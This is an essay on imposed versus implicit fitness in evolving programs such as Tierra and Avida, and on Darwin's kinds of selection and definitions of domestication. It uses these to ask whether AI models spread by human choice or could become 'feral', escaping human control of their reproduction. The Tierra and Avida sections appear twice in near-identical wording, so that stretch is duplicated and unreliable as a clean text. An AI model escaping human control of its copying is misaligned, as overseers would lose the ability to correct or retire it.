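# Do markets and developers select AI models by imposed or by implicit fitness?

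## Fitness set by an experimenter and fitness that arises from copying

Digital evolution is the study of computer programs that evolve. The computer copies the programs in its memory, occasionally with errors. Most errors break the program, but a few produce a variant that leaves more copies than its neighbours do, and after enough rounds its descendants fill the memory. Biologists like these systems because they are fast. Ofria and Wilke report in *Avida* that 10,000 programs on a desktop machine go through 20,000 generations a day, while a similar experiment with bacteria took more than ten years. Engineers use related methods to search for designs that nobody knows how to write down directly.

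Fitness is imposed when an experimenter writes a score and has the computer copy the programs that score well. It is implicit when nobody writes a score, and the programs that become most numerous are those that leave the most copies under the conditions in the computer's memory.

The distinction now matters for artificial intelligence because AI models also exist in copies. A developer runs one model on many machines and retires another, users switch between products, and engineers make new models from a published model's weights, the numbers that training produced. It is an open question whether the judgement of developers and buyers plays the same role as an experimenter's score, or whether the models that spread are just the ones that are good at spreading. Evolving programs are a good place to start, since every rule of a simulated world can be inspected.

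### What selection requires

Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's argument to three conditions: individuals differ from one another (variation), different kinds of individual survive and reproduce at different rates (differential fitness), and parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to later generations (heritable fitness). The population changes while all three hold. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, considered this perhaps the most commonly cited summary of the theory, though he proposed two new formulations.

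Lewontin pointed out that the conditions don't specify a mechanism of inheritance, which could be genetic or cultural, or a reason why one kind reproduces faster than another. Nor do they require individuals to compete for anything scarce. For example, two strains of bacteria in more broth than they can use will still shift in proportion if one divides faster.

He also described test-tube experiments by Spiegelman and his colleagues, who mixed RNA with its building blocks and an enzyme that copies it. One mutant molecule resisted a chemical that slows the copying. With the chemical present, the original RNA doubled every 4.1 minutes and the mutant every 2.0. Without it, both doubled every minute, so the mutant was fitter only when the chemical was there. Spiegelman's group chose the conditions but did not score the molecules, and the doubling times determined which RNA became more common.

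### A score that decides what the computer copies

The genetic algorithm is the clearest case of imposed fitness. Ofria and Wilke describe the steps that its many variants share. The computer generates random candidate solutions to a problem, scores each one for quality, and keeps a subset, mainly by score. It then varies the survivors, by random changes or by recombining pieces of them, and repeats the process from the scoring step until some candidate is good enough. If the problem is to plan a short delivery route, the score is the length of the route, and long routes disappear from the population because the algorithm stops copying them.

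Each candidate route is a row of data that the experimenter's program reads, scores and duplicates, much as a breeder picks which animals to mate. The route does nothing to bring about its own copying. Taylor, in *Creativity in Evolution*, calls such a fitness function extrinsic, and observes that the population moves towards a peak fixed in advance and generally stays there once it arrives.

The fitness peak can move even when an experimenter sets the fitness function. Taylor cites work by Hillis, who evolved programs for sorting lists of numbers alongside a population of the lists themselves. The programs scored higher for sorting correctly and the lists for making them fail, so each side's improvement made the other's task harder. The resulting programs were better than those Hillis evolved against a fixed set of tests. But Hillis still wrote both scoring rules, so a sorting program could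 succeed only by sorting.

Thomas Ray, an ecologist at the University of Delaware, argued that if the designer fixes the means of selection, the evolving things can never discover a way of succeeding that the designer did not think of. He thought this was a severe limit, and in the early 1990s he built a system without a fitness score.

### Tierra

*Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms* describes Ray's system, Tierra, as a small economy in which processor time serves as energy and memory as space. Tierra is a computer simulated inside another computer. Ray chose this design partly for safety. Programs that evolved in a real machine's own code might turn into viruses that would be hard to eradicate, whereas a Tierran program is only data to the host machine.

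Tierra's memory held about 60,000 instructions in most of Ray's work. He put one 80-instruction program into it, which he had first written to debug the simulator. The program only makes copies of itself. It finds the markers at its beginning and end and subtracts one address from the other to get its length. It then reserves a block of memory of that length, copies its instructions there one at a time, and splits off the block as a separate program before starting on the next copy. The first copy takes 839 executed instructions and each later one takes 813.

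A few rules of the simulated operating system govern everything else.

- **Processor time.** Programs wait in a circular queue and each runs for a short slice in its turn. Ray could make the slice the same for all, which favours short programs because they have less to copy, or scale it with a program's length, which can remove that advantage or reverse it.
- **Removal.** When programs fill about 80% of the memory, a routine that Ray named the reaper starts to delete them from the top of a second queue. New programs join at the bottom. Executing a faulty instruction moves a program up, so defective programs die early and the rest die mostly of age.
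- **Memory.** Only the owner of a block may write to it. Any program may read the block, however, and may execute the code in it.
- **Errors.** The system flips a random bit somewhere in memory about once in every 10,000 instructions executed, and flips bits more often during copying, about once in every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions moved.

Programs on ordinary computers jump to a numbered address. In Tierra, a jump instead carries a short pattern of 0s and 1s, written with two kinds of do-nothing instruction. The system searches outward for the nearest complementary pattern, and execution continues from there. The search can go past the edge of the program that issued the jump, and in most runs it reached 200 to 400 instructions.

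After about 400,000 executed instructions, some 375 copies of the ancestor filled the memory, and the reaper began removing programs. Equal slices of processor time led the programs to grow shorter, although nobody had set shortness as a goal. At the highest error rate the population could tolerate, about one copying error every four generations, runs settled at lengths between 22 and 30 instructions. The shortest self-copier, at 22 instructions, reproduced in 146 steps, while the ancestor had needed 839, or 5.75 times as many.

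Tierra became famous for the programs' effects on one another. In the ancestor, the copying routine begins with the marker 1100, and the whole program ends with the marker 1110. A single bit flip turns the first marker into the second. A program with that error finds what looks like its own end about halfway along, computes its length as 45, and copies only its first 45 instructions into its offspring. The offspring has no copying routine, so it cannot reproduce alone in memory. When an ancestor is nearby, the offspring finds the ancestor's copying routine and runs it to copy itself. Ray called these programs parasites, and they typically appeared within the first few million instructions of a run.

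The parasites did not harm their hosts directly, since running another program's code does not damage it. They did outcompete the hosts for space, because they had only 45 instructions to copy, but they depended on the hosts' copying routines. Once hosts grew scarce, most parasites had no such routine within reach and their calls failed. The errors pushed them up the reaper's queue, and the hosts recovered. When grown together, the two populations rose and fell in the same cycles as predators and prey.

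Some programs of 79 instructions then resisted the parasites, and for long periods parasites kept appearing but failed to spread. Occasionally a parasite of 51 instructions overcame this resistance. Another line, which Ray called hyper-parasites, had two changes to the copying code. When a parasite borrowed a hyper-parasite's copying code, control never returned to the parasite, and its processor was left with the hyper-parasite's location and size. From then on, the processor copied the hyper-parasite.

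Hyper-parasites drove the parasites extinct and left a population of close relatives. In that population a 61-instruction type spread that can reproduce only beside others like itself, because its jumps land in a neighbour's tail and run on from there into its own beginning. Relying on neighbours let it do with shorter markers, and it was 24% shorter than the ancestor. Finally programs of 27 instructions appeared that sat between two such cooperators, captured the processor as it passed from one to the other, and used it for their own copying. Ray called them cheaters. The whole sequence took about a billion executed instructions. (Words like "parasite" and "cheater" say whose processor time pays for whose copies. None of these programs has a motive.)

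In a run where a program's slice of processor time grew with the size of its memory block, Ray later found a program of 36 instructions that reserved a block of 72. It left half the block empty and got twice the processor time, without involving a neighbour. Ray's rule used block size as a stand-in for program size, and the two stopped matching once a program evolved to reserve memory it didn't use.

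### What made parasitism possible

Ray stressed that he had programmed none of these interactions, and Taylor answered that they appeared because Tierra's design made them very easy for evolution to find. I think both are right, since Ray didn't write a parasite but did write a program that needed only one flipped bit to produce one.

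## Fitness set by an experimenter and fitness that arises from copying

Digital evolution is the study of computer programs that evolve. The computer copies each program in its memory, occasionally with an error. Most errors break the program, but a few produce a variant that leaves more copies than its neighbours, and after enough rounds its descendants fill the memory. Biologists like such systems because they are fast. Ofria and Wilke report in *Avida* that a desktop machine can run 10,000 programs through 20,000 generations a day, while a similar experiment with bacteria took more than ten years. Engineers use related methods to search for designs that nobody knows how to write down directly.

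Fitness is imposed when an experimenter writes a score and has the computer copy the programs that score well. With implicit fitness, nobody writes a score, and the most numerous programs are the ones that left the most copies under the conditions in the computer's memory.

The distinction matters for artificial intelligence because AI models are also copied. A developer runs one model on many machines and retires another. Users switch between products. Engineers make new models from a published model's weights, the numbers that training produced. It is an open question whether the judgement of developers and buyers acts like an experimenter's score, or whether the models that spread are just the ones that are good at spreading. Evolving programs are a good place to start, because every rule of a simulated world can be inspected.

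### What selection requires

Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's argument to three conditions: individuals differ from one another (variation), different kinds of individual survive and reproduce at different rates (differential fitness), and parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to later generations (heredity). While all three hold, the population changes. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, considered this perhaps the most commonly cited summary of the theory, but proposed two new formulations.

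Lewontin pointed out that the conditions don't specify how traits are inherited, so inheritance can be genetic or cultural. They also don't specify why one kind reproduces faster than another, or require individuals to compete for scarce resources. Two strains of bacteria with more broth than they can use will still change in proportion if one divides faster.

He also described test-tube experiments by Spiegelman and his colleagues, who mixed RNA with its building blocks and an enzyme that copies it. One mutant molecule resisted a chemical that slows the copying. With the chemical in the mixture, the original RNA doubled every 4.1 minutes and the mutant every 2.0. Without it, both doubled every minute, so the mutant was fitter only when the chemical was present. Spiegelman's group chose the conditions but did not score the molecules. Differences in copying speed determined which ones became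 more common.

### A score that decides what the computer copies

The genetic algorithm is the clearest example of imposed fitness. Ofria and Wilke describe the steps that its many variants share. The computer generates random candidate solutions to a problem and assigns each one a number for its quality. It keeps a subset, chosen mainly by that number, and varies the survivors by changing them randomly or recombining pieces of them. It then evaluates the candidates again and repeats the process until one is good enough. If the problem is to plan a short delivery route, the number is the length of the route, and long routes disappear from the population because the algorithm stops copying them.

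The candidates do nothing to cause their own copying. A route is a row of data that the experimenter's program reads, scores and duplicates, much as a breeder picks which animals to mate. Taylor, in *Creativity in Evolution*, calls such a fitness function extrinsic and observes that the population moves towards a predefined peak and generally stays there.

The fitness peak can move even when an experimenter sets the fitness function. Taylor cites work by Hillis, who evolved programs for sorting numbers alongside a second population made up of the lists to be sorted. The programs gained fitness by sorting correctly and the lists gained it by defeating the programs, so improvement in either population made the other's task harder. The resulting programs beat those evolved against a fixed set of tests. But Hillis still defined how both populations were scored, so a program could succeed only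 by sorting.

Thomas Ray, an ecologist at the University of Delaware, thought imposed selection was severely limited. He argued that if the designer fixes the means of selection, the evolving things can never find a way of succeeding that the designer did not think of. In the early 1990s he built a system that did not use a fitness score.

### Tierra

*Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms* describes Ray's system Tierra (Spanish for Earth), a computer simulated inside another computer. Ray treats it as a small living world in which processor time serves as energy and memory as space. Ray chose to simulate the computer partly for safety, because programs that evolved in a real machine's own code might become viruses that would be hard to eradicate, while a Tierran program is only data to the host machine.

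Tierra's memory held about 60,000 instructions in most of Ray's work. He put one 80-instruction program into it, which he had first written to debug the simulator and which only copies itself. The program first finds the markers at its beginning and end and subtracts one address from the other to get its length. It reserves a block of memory of that length, copies its instructions into the block one at a time, and splits the block off as a separate program. The parent then starts on the next copy. The first copy takes 839 executed instructions and each later one takes 813.

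The simulated operating system gives each program in a circular queue a short slice of processor time in turn. Ray could make the slices equal, which favours short programs because they have less to copy, or scale them with program length, which can cancel or reverse that advantage.

Tierra also deletes programs once they fill about 80% of the memory. A routine that Ray named the reaper removes them from the top of a second queue. New programs join at the bottom, and a program moves up when one of its instructions fails, so defective programs are deleted early and the rest mostly because of age.

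The system also introduces errors. It flips a random bit in memory about once every 10,000 instructions executed, and flips bits more often during copying, about once every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions moved.

Two other rules in Tierra matter a good deal. First, only the owner of a block of memory may write to it, but any program may read the block and execute the code in it. Second, a jump specifies a short pattern of 0s and 1s, written with two kinds of do-nothing instruction, rather than a numbered address as on ordinary computers. The system searches outward for the nearest complementary pattern and continues execution from there. The search can extend beyond the program that issued the jump, with a usual reach of 200 to 400 instructions.

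After some 400,000 executed instructions, about 375 copies of the ancestor filled the memory and the reaper began removing programs. When Ray's settings favoured small size, the programs grew shorter. At the highest error rate the population could survive, about one copying error every four generations, runs settled at lengths between 22 and 30 instructions. The shortest self-copier, at 22 instructions, reproduced in 146 steps, 5.75 times as fast as the ancestor, which took 839.

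Tierra is best known for how its programs came to exploit one another. In the ancestor, the copying routine begins with the marker 1100, and the whole program ends with the marker 1110. A single bit flip turns the first marker into the second. A program with that error finds an end marker about halfway along, calculates its length as 45, and copies only its first 45 instructions into its offspring. The offspring has no copying routine, so it cannot reproduce alone. If an ancestor is nearby, the offspring can run the ancestor's copying routine to produce another 45-instruction program. Ray called these programs parasites, and they typically appeared within the first few million instructions of a run.

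The parasites did not damage their hosts directly, because running code does not wear it out. They outcompeted the hosts for space because they had only 45 instructions to copy, but they needed the hosts' copying routine to reproduce. When hosts grew scarce, most parasites had no copying routine within reach, so their calls failed. These failures moved them up the reaper's queue, and the hosts recovered. When grown together, the two populations rose and fell in the same kind of cycles as predators and prey.

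Some programs of 79 instructions then resisted the parasites. For long periods parasites kept appearing but failed to spread, though occasionally one of 51 instructions succeeded. Another line, which Ray called hyper-parasites, had two changes to its code. When a parasite used a hyper-parasite's copying routine, control never returned to the parasite, and its processor was left with the hyper-parasite's location and size. From then on, the processor copied the hyper-parasite.

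Hyper-parasites drove the parasites extinct and left a population of close relatives. In that population a 61-instruction type spread that can reproduce only beside others like itself, because its jumps land in a neighbour's tail and run on from there into its own beginning. Reliance on neighbours let it do with shorter markers, and it was 24% shorter than the ancestor. Finally programs of 27 instructions appeared that sat between two such cooperators, captured the processor as it passed from one to the other, and turned it to their own copying. Ray called them cheaters. The whole sequence took about a billion executed instructions. (Words like "parasite" and "cheater" record whose processor time pays for whose copies. None of these programs has a motive.)

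A later case did not involve a neighbour. In a run where a program's slice of time grew with the size of its memory block, Ray found a program of 36 instructions that reserved a block of 72. It left half the block unused and received twice the processor time. Ray's rule used block size as a stand-in for program size, but after fifteen billion instructions the two no longer matched.

### What made parasitism possible

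Ray stressed that he had programmed none of these interactions. Taylor countered that they appeared because fairly specific features of Tierra and of the hand-written ancestor made them very easy for evolution to find. Both are right, since Ray wrote no parasite but flipping a single bit in the program he wrote could produce one.

The rule on memory had the largest effect. Tierra lets a program use its neighbour's code but not overwrite it, and systems with looser or stricter rules behaved differently. In Core World, which Steen Rasmussen built a year earlier, programs could write anywhere. Ofria and Wilke recount that the programs soon copied code into one another until no working self-copier survived. In Avida, a later system modelled on Tierra, programs by default cannot read one another's instructions, so, as Taylor notes, parasitism like Tierra's cannot emerge.

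Because calls searched by pattern, a parasite's call went to the nearest copying routine, whichever host it belonged to, so the parasite could copy itself wherever hosts were dense. The ancestor's layout also helped, since Ray had written the copying routine as a separate block that any program could call and that returned control at the end. The parasite also needed some advantage from losing half its code, and it had one wherever Ray's settings favoured small programs.

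Tierra's parasites depended on both the absence of a score and the shared memory. A score would have kept parasitism from being an advantage, and the shared memory made parasitism possible. AI agents would need some counterpart to that shared memory to behave like Tierra's programs.

The absence of a score also did not produce ever more complex programs. In *Open-Ended Artificial Evolution*, Standish measured the complexity of programs in a Tierra run of six billion instructions by estimating how much of each program could change without altering its behaviour towards others. Program lengths rose from 80 instructions to 526, but complexity showed no sign of rising. He conceded that the run was not especially long, but also reported that Tierra and Avida are widely recognised to adapt quickly to a simple environment and then stop producing anything new.

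### Avida, a mixed case

Ray had suggested putting useful code inside his programs and rewarding good results with extra processor time. Chris Adami began work along these lines in 1992, using Tierra. He wanted programs to add two numbers without being told how, and Ofria and Wilke describe his method. He monitored each program's inputs and outputs, and gave it extra processor cycles whenever an output equalled the sum of two inputs. If the bonus exceeded the cycles used to compute the sum, the program could use the remainder to copy itself. Programs that could do simple tasks evolved.

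Adami, Ofria and C. Titus Brown began building Avida in 1993. Each Avida program has its own simulated processor and memory. To reproduce, it must copy its instructions one by one, with occasional errors, and the system places the offspring at random in the population, usually overwriting another program. The program can also read numbers, operate on them and output a result. *The phenotypic plasticity of an evolving digital organism* (Fortuna, 2022) lists nine logical operations that the system checks for. The researcher defines the available tasks and sets the consequences of performing them (Fortuna, Zaman and colleagues, 2013, *Evolving Digital Ecological Networks*).

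Some descriptions of Avida class its fitness as implicit because no routine ranks the programs and duplicates the best. Every program copies itself or dies out, and the researcher measures its fitness afterwards. In the lab book of Avida-ED, a version for teaching, fitness is the rate at which a program acquires energy divided by the energy it needs to produce an offspring, which equals the rate at which it produces offspring.

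The numerator of that fraction is the problem, because the researcher decides which calculations bring in energy and how much. Without these bonuses, Avida is like Tierra except that programs cannot access each other's code, and fitness is implicit. With them, a program may dominate by computing a logical function that is useful to it only because the researcher rewards it. protein.xyz's *Living Software* describes the population as adapting at once to an intrinsic landscape of self-reproduction and an externally imposed fitness function, and that seems the better account.

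The boundary is not perfectly sharp, because Ray also chose how Tierra allotted time to programs. When he made the time slices grow faster than program length, he favoured long programs about as surely as Adami favoured programs that add. But Adami's bonus for addition rewarded a specific behaviour he wanted, whereas Ray's time slices set a condition under which any behaviour might succeed. They differed in how closely they specified the outcome, which is a matter of degree.

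Standish credits Adami's group with showing rising complexity in programs that could gain processor cycles by performing a series of arithmetical operations, a result that Tierra had not produced. Avida also has parasites, but its designers supplied them. Fortuna and colleagues describe parasites that run inside a host, use its processor cycles, and can infect it only if the two perform at least one task in common.

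### One equation for both

The arithmetic of spreading is the same in all these systems. Suppose a population contains several types. Let *p* be one type's share of the population, and let *w* be the average number of its copies present at the next step for each one present now, counting survivors. Let *W* be the average of *w* over the whole population, with each type weighted by its share. Then the type's share at the next step is

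*p*′ = *p* × *w* / *W*

This is the replicator equation in its step-by-step form. A type's share grows if its *w* is above the average and shrinks if it is below. When change is continuous, the equation becomes d*p*/d*t* = *p* × (*f* − *F*), where *f* is the type's growth rate and *F* is the population's average growth rate.

Only relative fitness affects the types' shares. If the reaper removes half of every type, each *w* halves, *W* halves too, and the resulting shares are the same as without the removal. With two types, the ratio of their numbers is easiest to follow, because each step multiplies it by the ratio of their *w*s. Lewontin gave an example from evening primrose pollen, in which one kind outdid another by 2.7 to 1 in fertilisation. If nothing opposed this advantage, the losing gene would become ten times rarer in 2.3 generations.

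The equation holds whatever determines *w*. In a genetic algorithm, the experimenter's score sets *w* by determining how many copies the computer makes. In Tierra, *w* results from program lengths, time slices, errors and neighbouring programs, and an observer measures it by counting copies. *w* can also change. For a 45-instruction parasite, it is high among many hosts and close to zero among few, and the equation holds at each step with the current value of *w*. The equation assumes that offspring are the same type as their parents, so copying errors that turn one type into another require an additional term.

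Suppose two programs, A and B, each receive 120 units of processor time per step. A only copies itself, which takes 100 units per copy, so it makes 1.2 copies per step. B also performs a calculation that somebody finds useful, which takes another 20 units per copy, so it makes 1.0. If they start in equal numbers, the average is 1.1 copies per step, and A's share after one step is 0.5 × 1.2 / 1.1, or 54.5%. After ten steps the ratio of A to B is 1.2^10, or about 6.19, so A's share is 6.19 / 7.19, or 86%.

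An experimenter can reward B for the calculation by increasing its allowance. A 20% bonus raises the allowance to 144 units and B's rate to 1.2, level with A. A 44% bonus raises them to 172.8 units and 1.44 copies per step, so B outgrows A by a factor of 1.2, the same factor by which A outgrew B without a bonus. The last column below shows what happens if the experimenter stops the bonus after ten steps.

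| Step | A's share, no bonus | A's share, bonus throughout | A's share, bonus for ten steps only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 86% | 14% | 14% |
| 20 | 97% | 3% | 50% |
| 30 | 99.6% | 0.4% | 86% |

The calculation is as useful at step 30 as it was at step 10, but B loses ground because that usefulness had helped it only through the bonus.

In a real population of 375 programs, a share of 0.4% is one or two programs, which could die out by chance. No A would then be left to benefit when the payments stop, but this would protect B only for a while. A copying error that disables the calculation turns a B into a program that saves the 20 units, and without payments, under the conditions of the memory alone, that program outcompetes B as A did.

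Shares alone do not show whether fitness is imposed or implicit. B's share could climb from 50% to 86% in ten steps along the same curve whether B copies itself faster unaided or an experimenter is paying for its growth. Stopping the payments would distinguish the two cases.

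## Degrees of human control, from breeding to going feral

In many arrangements between a written score and no score at all, people decide part of what gets copied. Animal breeding is the oldest of these, and some breeds depend on their keepers much as an Avida program depends on its bonus. In *The Origin of Species*, Darwin repeated a report that most chicks of the best short-beaked tumbler pigeons died in the egg because they could not break out, so fanciers helped them hatch. The short beak lasted because people liked it and gave this help, whereas Darwin thought that in nature every chick with a weak beak would die.

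### Darwin's three kinds of selection

Darwin divided selection into methodical, unconscious and natural, and defined the first two in *Selection by Man*, a chapter of his *Variation of Animals and Plants under Domestication* (1868). In methodical selection, a person systematically tries to change a breed to fit a predetermined standard. In unconscious selection, people keep the animals they value most and destroy those they value least, with no thought of altering the breed. In natural selection, individuals with a useful variation have a better chance of surviving and breeding, and harmful variations die out, without human involvement.

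Darwin's examples of the methodical breeder were men like Robert Bakewell, who greatly changed the form of his livestock within his own lifetime. He thought the work took years of patience and a rare eye. Celebrated breeders showed him animals that looked alike to him and explained why they would mate particular pairs.

The first chapter of *The Origin of Species* illustrates unconscious selection with a man who keeps pointers. He gets the best dogs he can and breeds from the best of those, but does not wish to change the breed. Darwin was sure that it would change anyway over the centuries. He cited the livestock writer William Youatt, who described two flocks of Leicester sheep owned by Mr Buckley and Mr Burgess. Both men had bred purely from Bakewell's stock for more than fifty years, and nobody suspected either of crossing in other blood. Yet the flocks differed so much that they looked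 like separate varieties, which neither owner had intended.

Two flocks provide little evidence, and selection may not explain all of the difference. Small populations also drift apart by chance. *The concepts of "domestication" and "artificial selection"* (Alvarez Tostado Reyes, Juárez-Barrera and Bueno-Hernández, 2026) lists this drift among the causes of domestication that Darwin missed.

Darwin illustrates natural selection with an imaginary wolf pack. If deer become common, or other prey scarce, in the season when wolves are hungriest, the swiftest and slimmest wolves have the best chance of surviving, and the wolves become faster over the generations. He saw no more reason to doubt this than to doubt that people can make greyhounds faster, whether they breed for speed or just keep their best dogs.

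Methodical, unconscious and natural selection have no sharp boundaries between them. Someone who keeps a fine animal will usually breed from it hoping for more like it, so only extreme cases of methodical and unconscious selection can be told apart. Domestic animals that must find their own food for part of the year also undergo natural selection, since some cope better than others with the local country. Alvarez Tostado Reyes and colleagues therefore read Darwin as describing a continuum.

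Unconscious selection is the middle case, because human preferences determine which animals breed but nobody plans how the breed will change. Darwin made the same point about pears. Roman gardeners grew the best pear they could get, and when a slightly better one appeared they grew that, never imagining the fruit that people would eventually eat. So people's choices can create a measure of success that nobody has written down.

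### Control of reproduction, and the trouble with cats

Biologists most often define domestication by human control of reproduction. Alvarez Tostado Reyes and colleagues trace this criterion to the second half of the nineteenth century, when it circulated in acclimatisation societies, which moved useful species to new countries. Control of reproduction matters because whoever decides which animals mate also decides which genes can reach the next generation, and so can breed for traits that would fail in the wild. In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Friederich use this criterion in an argument about AI. They count a population as domesticated when humans make its reproductive decisions, and as feral when it escapes and regains control of its own reproduction.

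Darwin noticed how much selective breeding depends on control over mating. Pigeons can be mated for life, so a breeder can keep many breeds pure in one aviary. Cats wander at night, so people cannot choose their mates, and Darwin hardly ever saw anyone keep up a distinct breed of cat, although people valued cats highly.

By this criterion the house cat is at best partly domesticated, because most cats still choose their own mates. *Genetics of randomly bred cats* describes street, barn and house cats as semi-domesticated in their behaviour. They do not necessarily need people for mating, shelter, safety or food, and they can quickly return to a wild state. People have used this ability by releasing cats on islands to eradicate other invasive animals, and the cats then became invasive themselves.

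*Cranial volume and palate length of cats* rejects the label "semi-domesticated" as inaccurate, arguing that humans have certainly selected cats for docility and that cats were useful to people because they protected grain from rodents. The two views of cats could both be right, because the label concerns who controls mating now, while the paper's objection concerns whether living with humans has changed the animal.

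The wider definition of domestication is just as unsettled. *Unravelling domestication*, which introduces a collection of papers, finds no consensus. It describes a proposal by Spengler and colleagues to include every organism whose evolution humans have significantly altered, which would include rats and body lice. Kohl (2025), in *Domestication is adaptive evolution in response to human use*, objects to another proposal, by Lord and colleagues, which counts a population as domesticated if it sustains itself and lives only in human surroundings. Under that definition, bed bugs would qualify and racehorses would not. House cats would count as domesticated in Europe, where they depend on human settings, but not in Australia, where they live wild.

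Control of reproduction as a criterion avoids these results, but it leaves out who feeds the animals. *Stable isotopes unveil one millennium of domestic cat paleoecology in Europe* defines feral cats as fully independent of people, a stricter condition than choosing their own mates. A barn cat that mates freely and eats from a farmer's bowl is feral by Boudry and Friederich's definition but not by this one.

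### Darwinian spaces

Lewontin's three conditions, which the test-tube RNA and the two strains of bacteria both met, separate populations that can evolve by natural selection from those that cannot. Godfrey-Smith's *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (2009) calls any collection of things that can evolve this way a Darwinian population, but it also grades these populations from paradigm cases to marginal ones. Each has a position in an abstract "Darwinian space", whose axes measure properties that affect how the population will evolve. Burian (2010) counts eight axes in his review of the book.

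One is the fidelity of heredity, or how closely offspring resemble their parents. If it is too low, copying mistakes destroy adaptations faster than selection can accumulate them. Perfect copying doesn't work either, because it produces nothing new to select. Boudry and Friederich report that the machinery that copies DNA makes about one mistake in 100,000 letters, and that after proofreading and repair the rate in cells with a nucleus is generally no more than one in ten billion per generation. Tierra's error rate was far higher, but its programs could survive it because they were so short.

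Fitness landscapes also vary in smoothness. On a smooth landscape, a small change in an organism makes a small change in its reproductive success, so a population can improve step by step. On a rugged landscape, the population gets stuck because every path to something better leads through something much worse. Tierra's landscape had at least one abrupt change, where a single bit flip produced its first parasites.

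Godfrey-Smith also asks how much differences in success depend on individuals' own features. In Burian's example, lightning kills one of two twins before they reproduce, while the other has many children. Nothing about the twins themselves explains the difference. When most differences in success arise this way, the population changes by drift.

Two further axes measure how much variation there is and how far one individual's reproduction reduces another's. Lewontin's bacteria with more broth than they could use would score low on the second. *Defining Paradigm Darwinian Populations* (2022) argues that this competition is a core attribute of the paradigm cases. The remaining three axes describe whether each new life passes through a bottleneck such as a single cell, whether only some members or parts reproduce, and how tightly the whole is integrated. A human being or an oak scores high on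 these three, and a buffalo herd does not.

Paradigm cases, the populations in which selection can accumulate small improvements into something new and useful, score high on most axes. Marginal cases score low on at least one. Boudry and Friederich's examples include empires, which grow at different rates without clearly producing offspring, and most computer viruses, which spread at different rates but do not mutate.

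A population can also move through the space. In their reviews of the book, Dennett, Sterelny and colleagues (2011) discuss "de-Darwinizing", Godfrey-Smith's term for movement away from the paradigm corner. When single cells joined to form bodies, their descendants largely stopped competing with one another, though cancer brings the competition back. An egg cell may leave descendants in the next generation and a skin cell does not, because of where each sits in the body.

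Breeding also moves a population, but the eight axes show this poorly. Dogs in a kennel inherit traits faithfully, vary widely, and breed or not depending on their own features, so on these axes a kennel may lie close to a wolf pack. Boudry and Friederich therefore add a dimension for how far intelligent agents direct the process, which they consider the most important one for predicting what will evolve. They argue that the more foresight steers selection, the less paradigmatically Darwinian it is. Dogs support at least the claim about prediction. Breeders have often killed aggressive dogs or kept them from breeding, and many breeds are now meek and obedient, the opposite of what one would expect from unguided selection.

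### Five tests of control

A single scale of directedness still combines several kinds of control that can vary independently, as they do for the barn cat. Five questions distinguish them, drawn from the sources above but not listed together in any of them. In these questions, "selector" means whoever or whatever determines which variants are copied and which are dropped.

Darwin's division amounts to asking who sets the measure of success. It may be a breeder with a written standard, an owner who keeps the dogs he likes, or nobody.

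*Who does the copying?* Godfrey-Smith calls genes "scaffolded" reproducers because the cell's machinery copies them, whereas a cell reproduces with its own machinery and needs only resources from outside. Routes in a genetic algorithm and parasites in Tierra are scaffolded in the same way as genes.

*Who supplies the resources?* Darwin observed that a breeder feeds long-beaked and short-beaked pigeons the same food and protects his animals through each season as far as he can. This shelters them from much of the natural selection faced by animals that find their own food.

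*Who can end a lineage?* Plant growers walk along their seedbeds and pull up rogues, the plants that depart from the standard. The power to remove one line and leave the rest matters here, because anyone who can switch off a computer can end everything on it.

Cases of selection differ in whether the selected things can change their selector. A delivery route cannot alter the formula that scores it, but deer can alter the wolves that hunt them, because when the deer get faster, only the faster wolves catch enough to eat. Breeding falls in between. Darwin warned that pigeon fanciers had not always valued slight differences as they did once several breeds were established, so changes in the pigeons had altered the fanciers' taste.

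The table applies the questions to the simulated systems and to dogs. The entries for feral dogs come mostly from the definition of "feral", not from field studies.

| | Who fixes the measure of success? | Who does the copying? | Who supplies the resources? | Who can end a lineage? | Can the selected things change their selector? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic algorithm | The experimenter, by a score | The experimenter's program | The experimenter | The experimenter's program, mainly by score | No, unless the tests evolve too, as in Hillis's work |
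| Tierra | Nobody | Each program, or a parasite using its host's code | Ray, under general rules, though programs also capture one another's processors | The reaper, mostly by age and errors | Yes: hosts, parasites and cheaters are part of one another's conditions |
| Avida with bonuses | The researcher in part, through the bonuses | Each program | The researcher, who gives more for chosen tasks | Other programs, whose offspring overwrite it | In part: competitors and parasites evolve, but the list of rewards does not |
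| Dog breeding | The breeder, by a standard or by liking | The dogs, in matings that the breeder allows | The owner | The breeder, by culling or refusing to breed | Slightly, when a new look changes taste |
| Feral dogs | Nobody | The dogs, with mates of their own choosing | The dogs, by hunting or scavenging, often on human waste | Hunger, disease and rivals, and people who can catch them | Yes: prey, rivals and disease respond |

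The rows do not fall neatly into one order. Tierra resembles feral dogs on the first and last questions, but its programs ran on processor time that Ray supplied, in a memory he could have cleared at any moment. Feral dogs are not confined in this way, although they may still live off human rubbish, and anyone who wants to get rid of them has to find them.

How something is copied is a poor guide to who is in control, since kennel dogs and feral dogs reproduce in the same way. But it does show how easily humans could lose control. An escaped dog can already reproduce and needs only a mate and food to go feral. A delivery route removed from a genetic algorithm is a row of data that cannot copy itself. The tumbler pigeon is between the two because it can lay eggs without a breeder, but many of its chicks cannot hatch without help.

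The first question can also have two answers at once, as it does for Avida with bonuses and for farm animals that forage for part of the year.

### Two senses of "selfish"

Writers on evolution use "selfish" in two ways, and confusing them makes breeding look more dangerous than it is. Richard Dawkins calls a gene selfish because copies of it persist across generations, and it can be described as if it were working to perpetuate itself. An animal dies and sexual reproduction breaks up its set of genes, but a stretch of DNA may last for thousands of generations. The word describes a pattern of copying and implies no motive. Dawkins stressed that selfish genes can produce altruistic animals.

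In the ordinary sense, a selfish individual looks after itself at the expense of others. Boudry and Friederich associate this sense with agents that understand their own situation and whose unconditional goals include their own survival.

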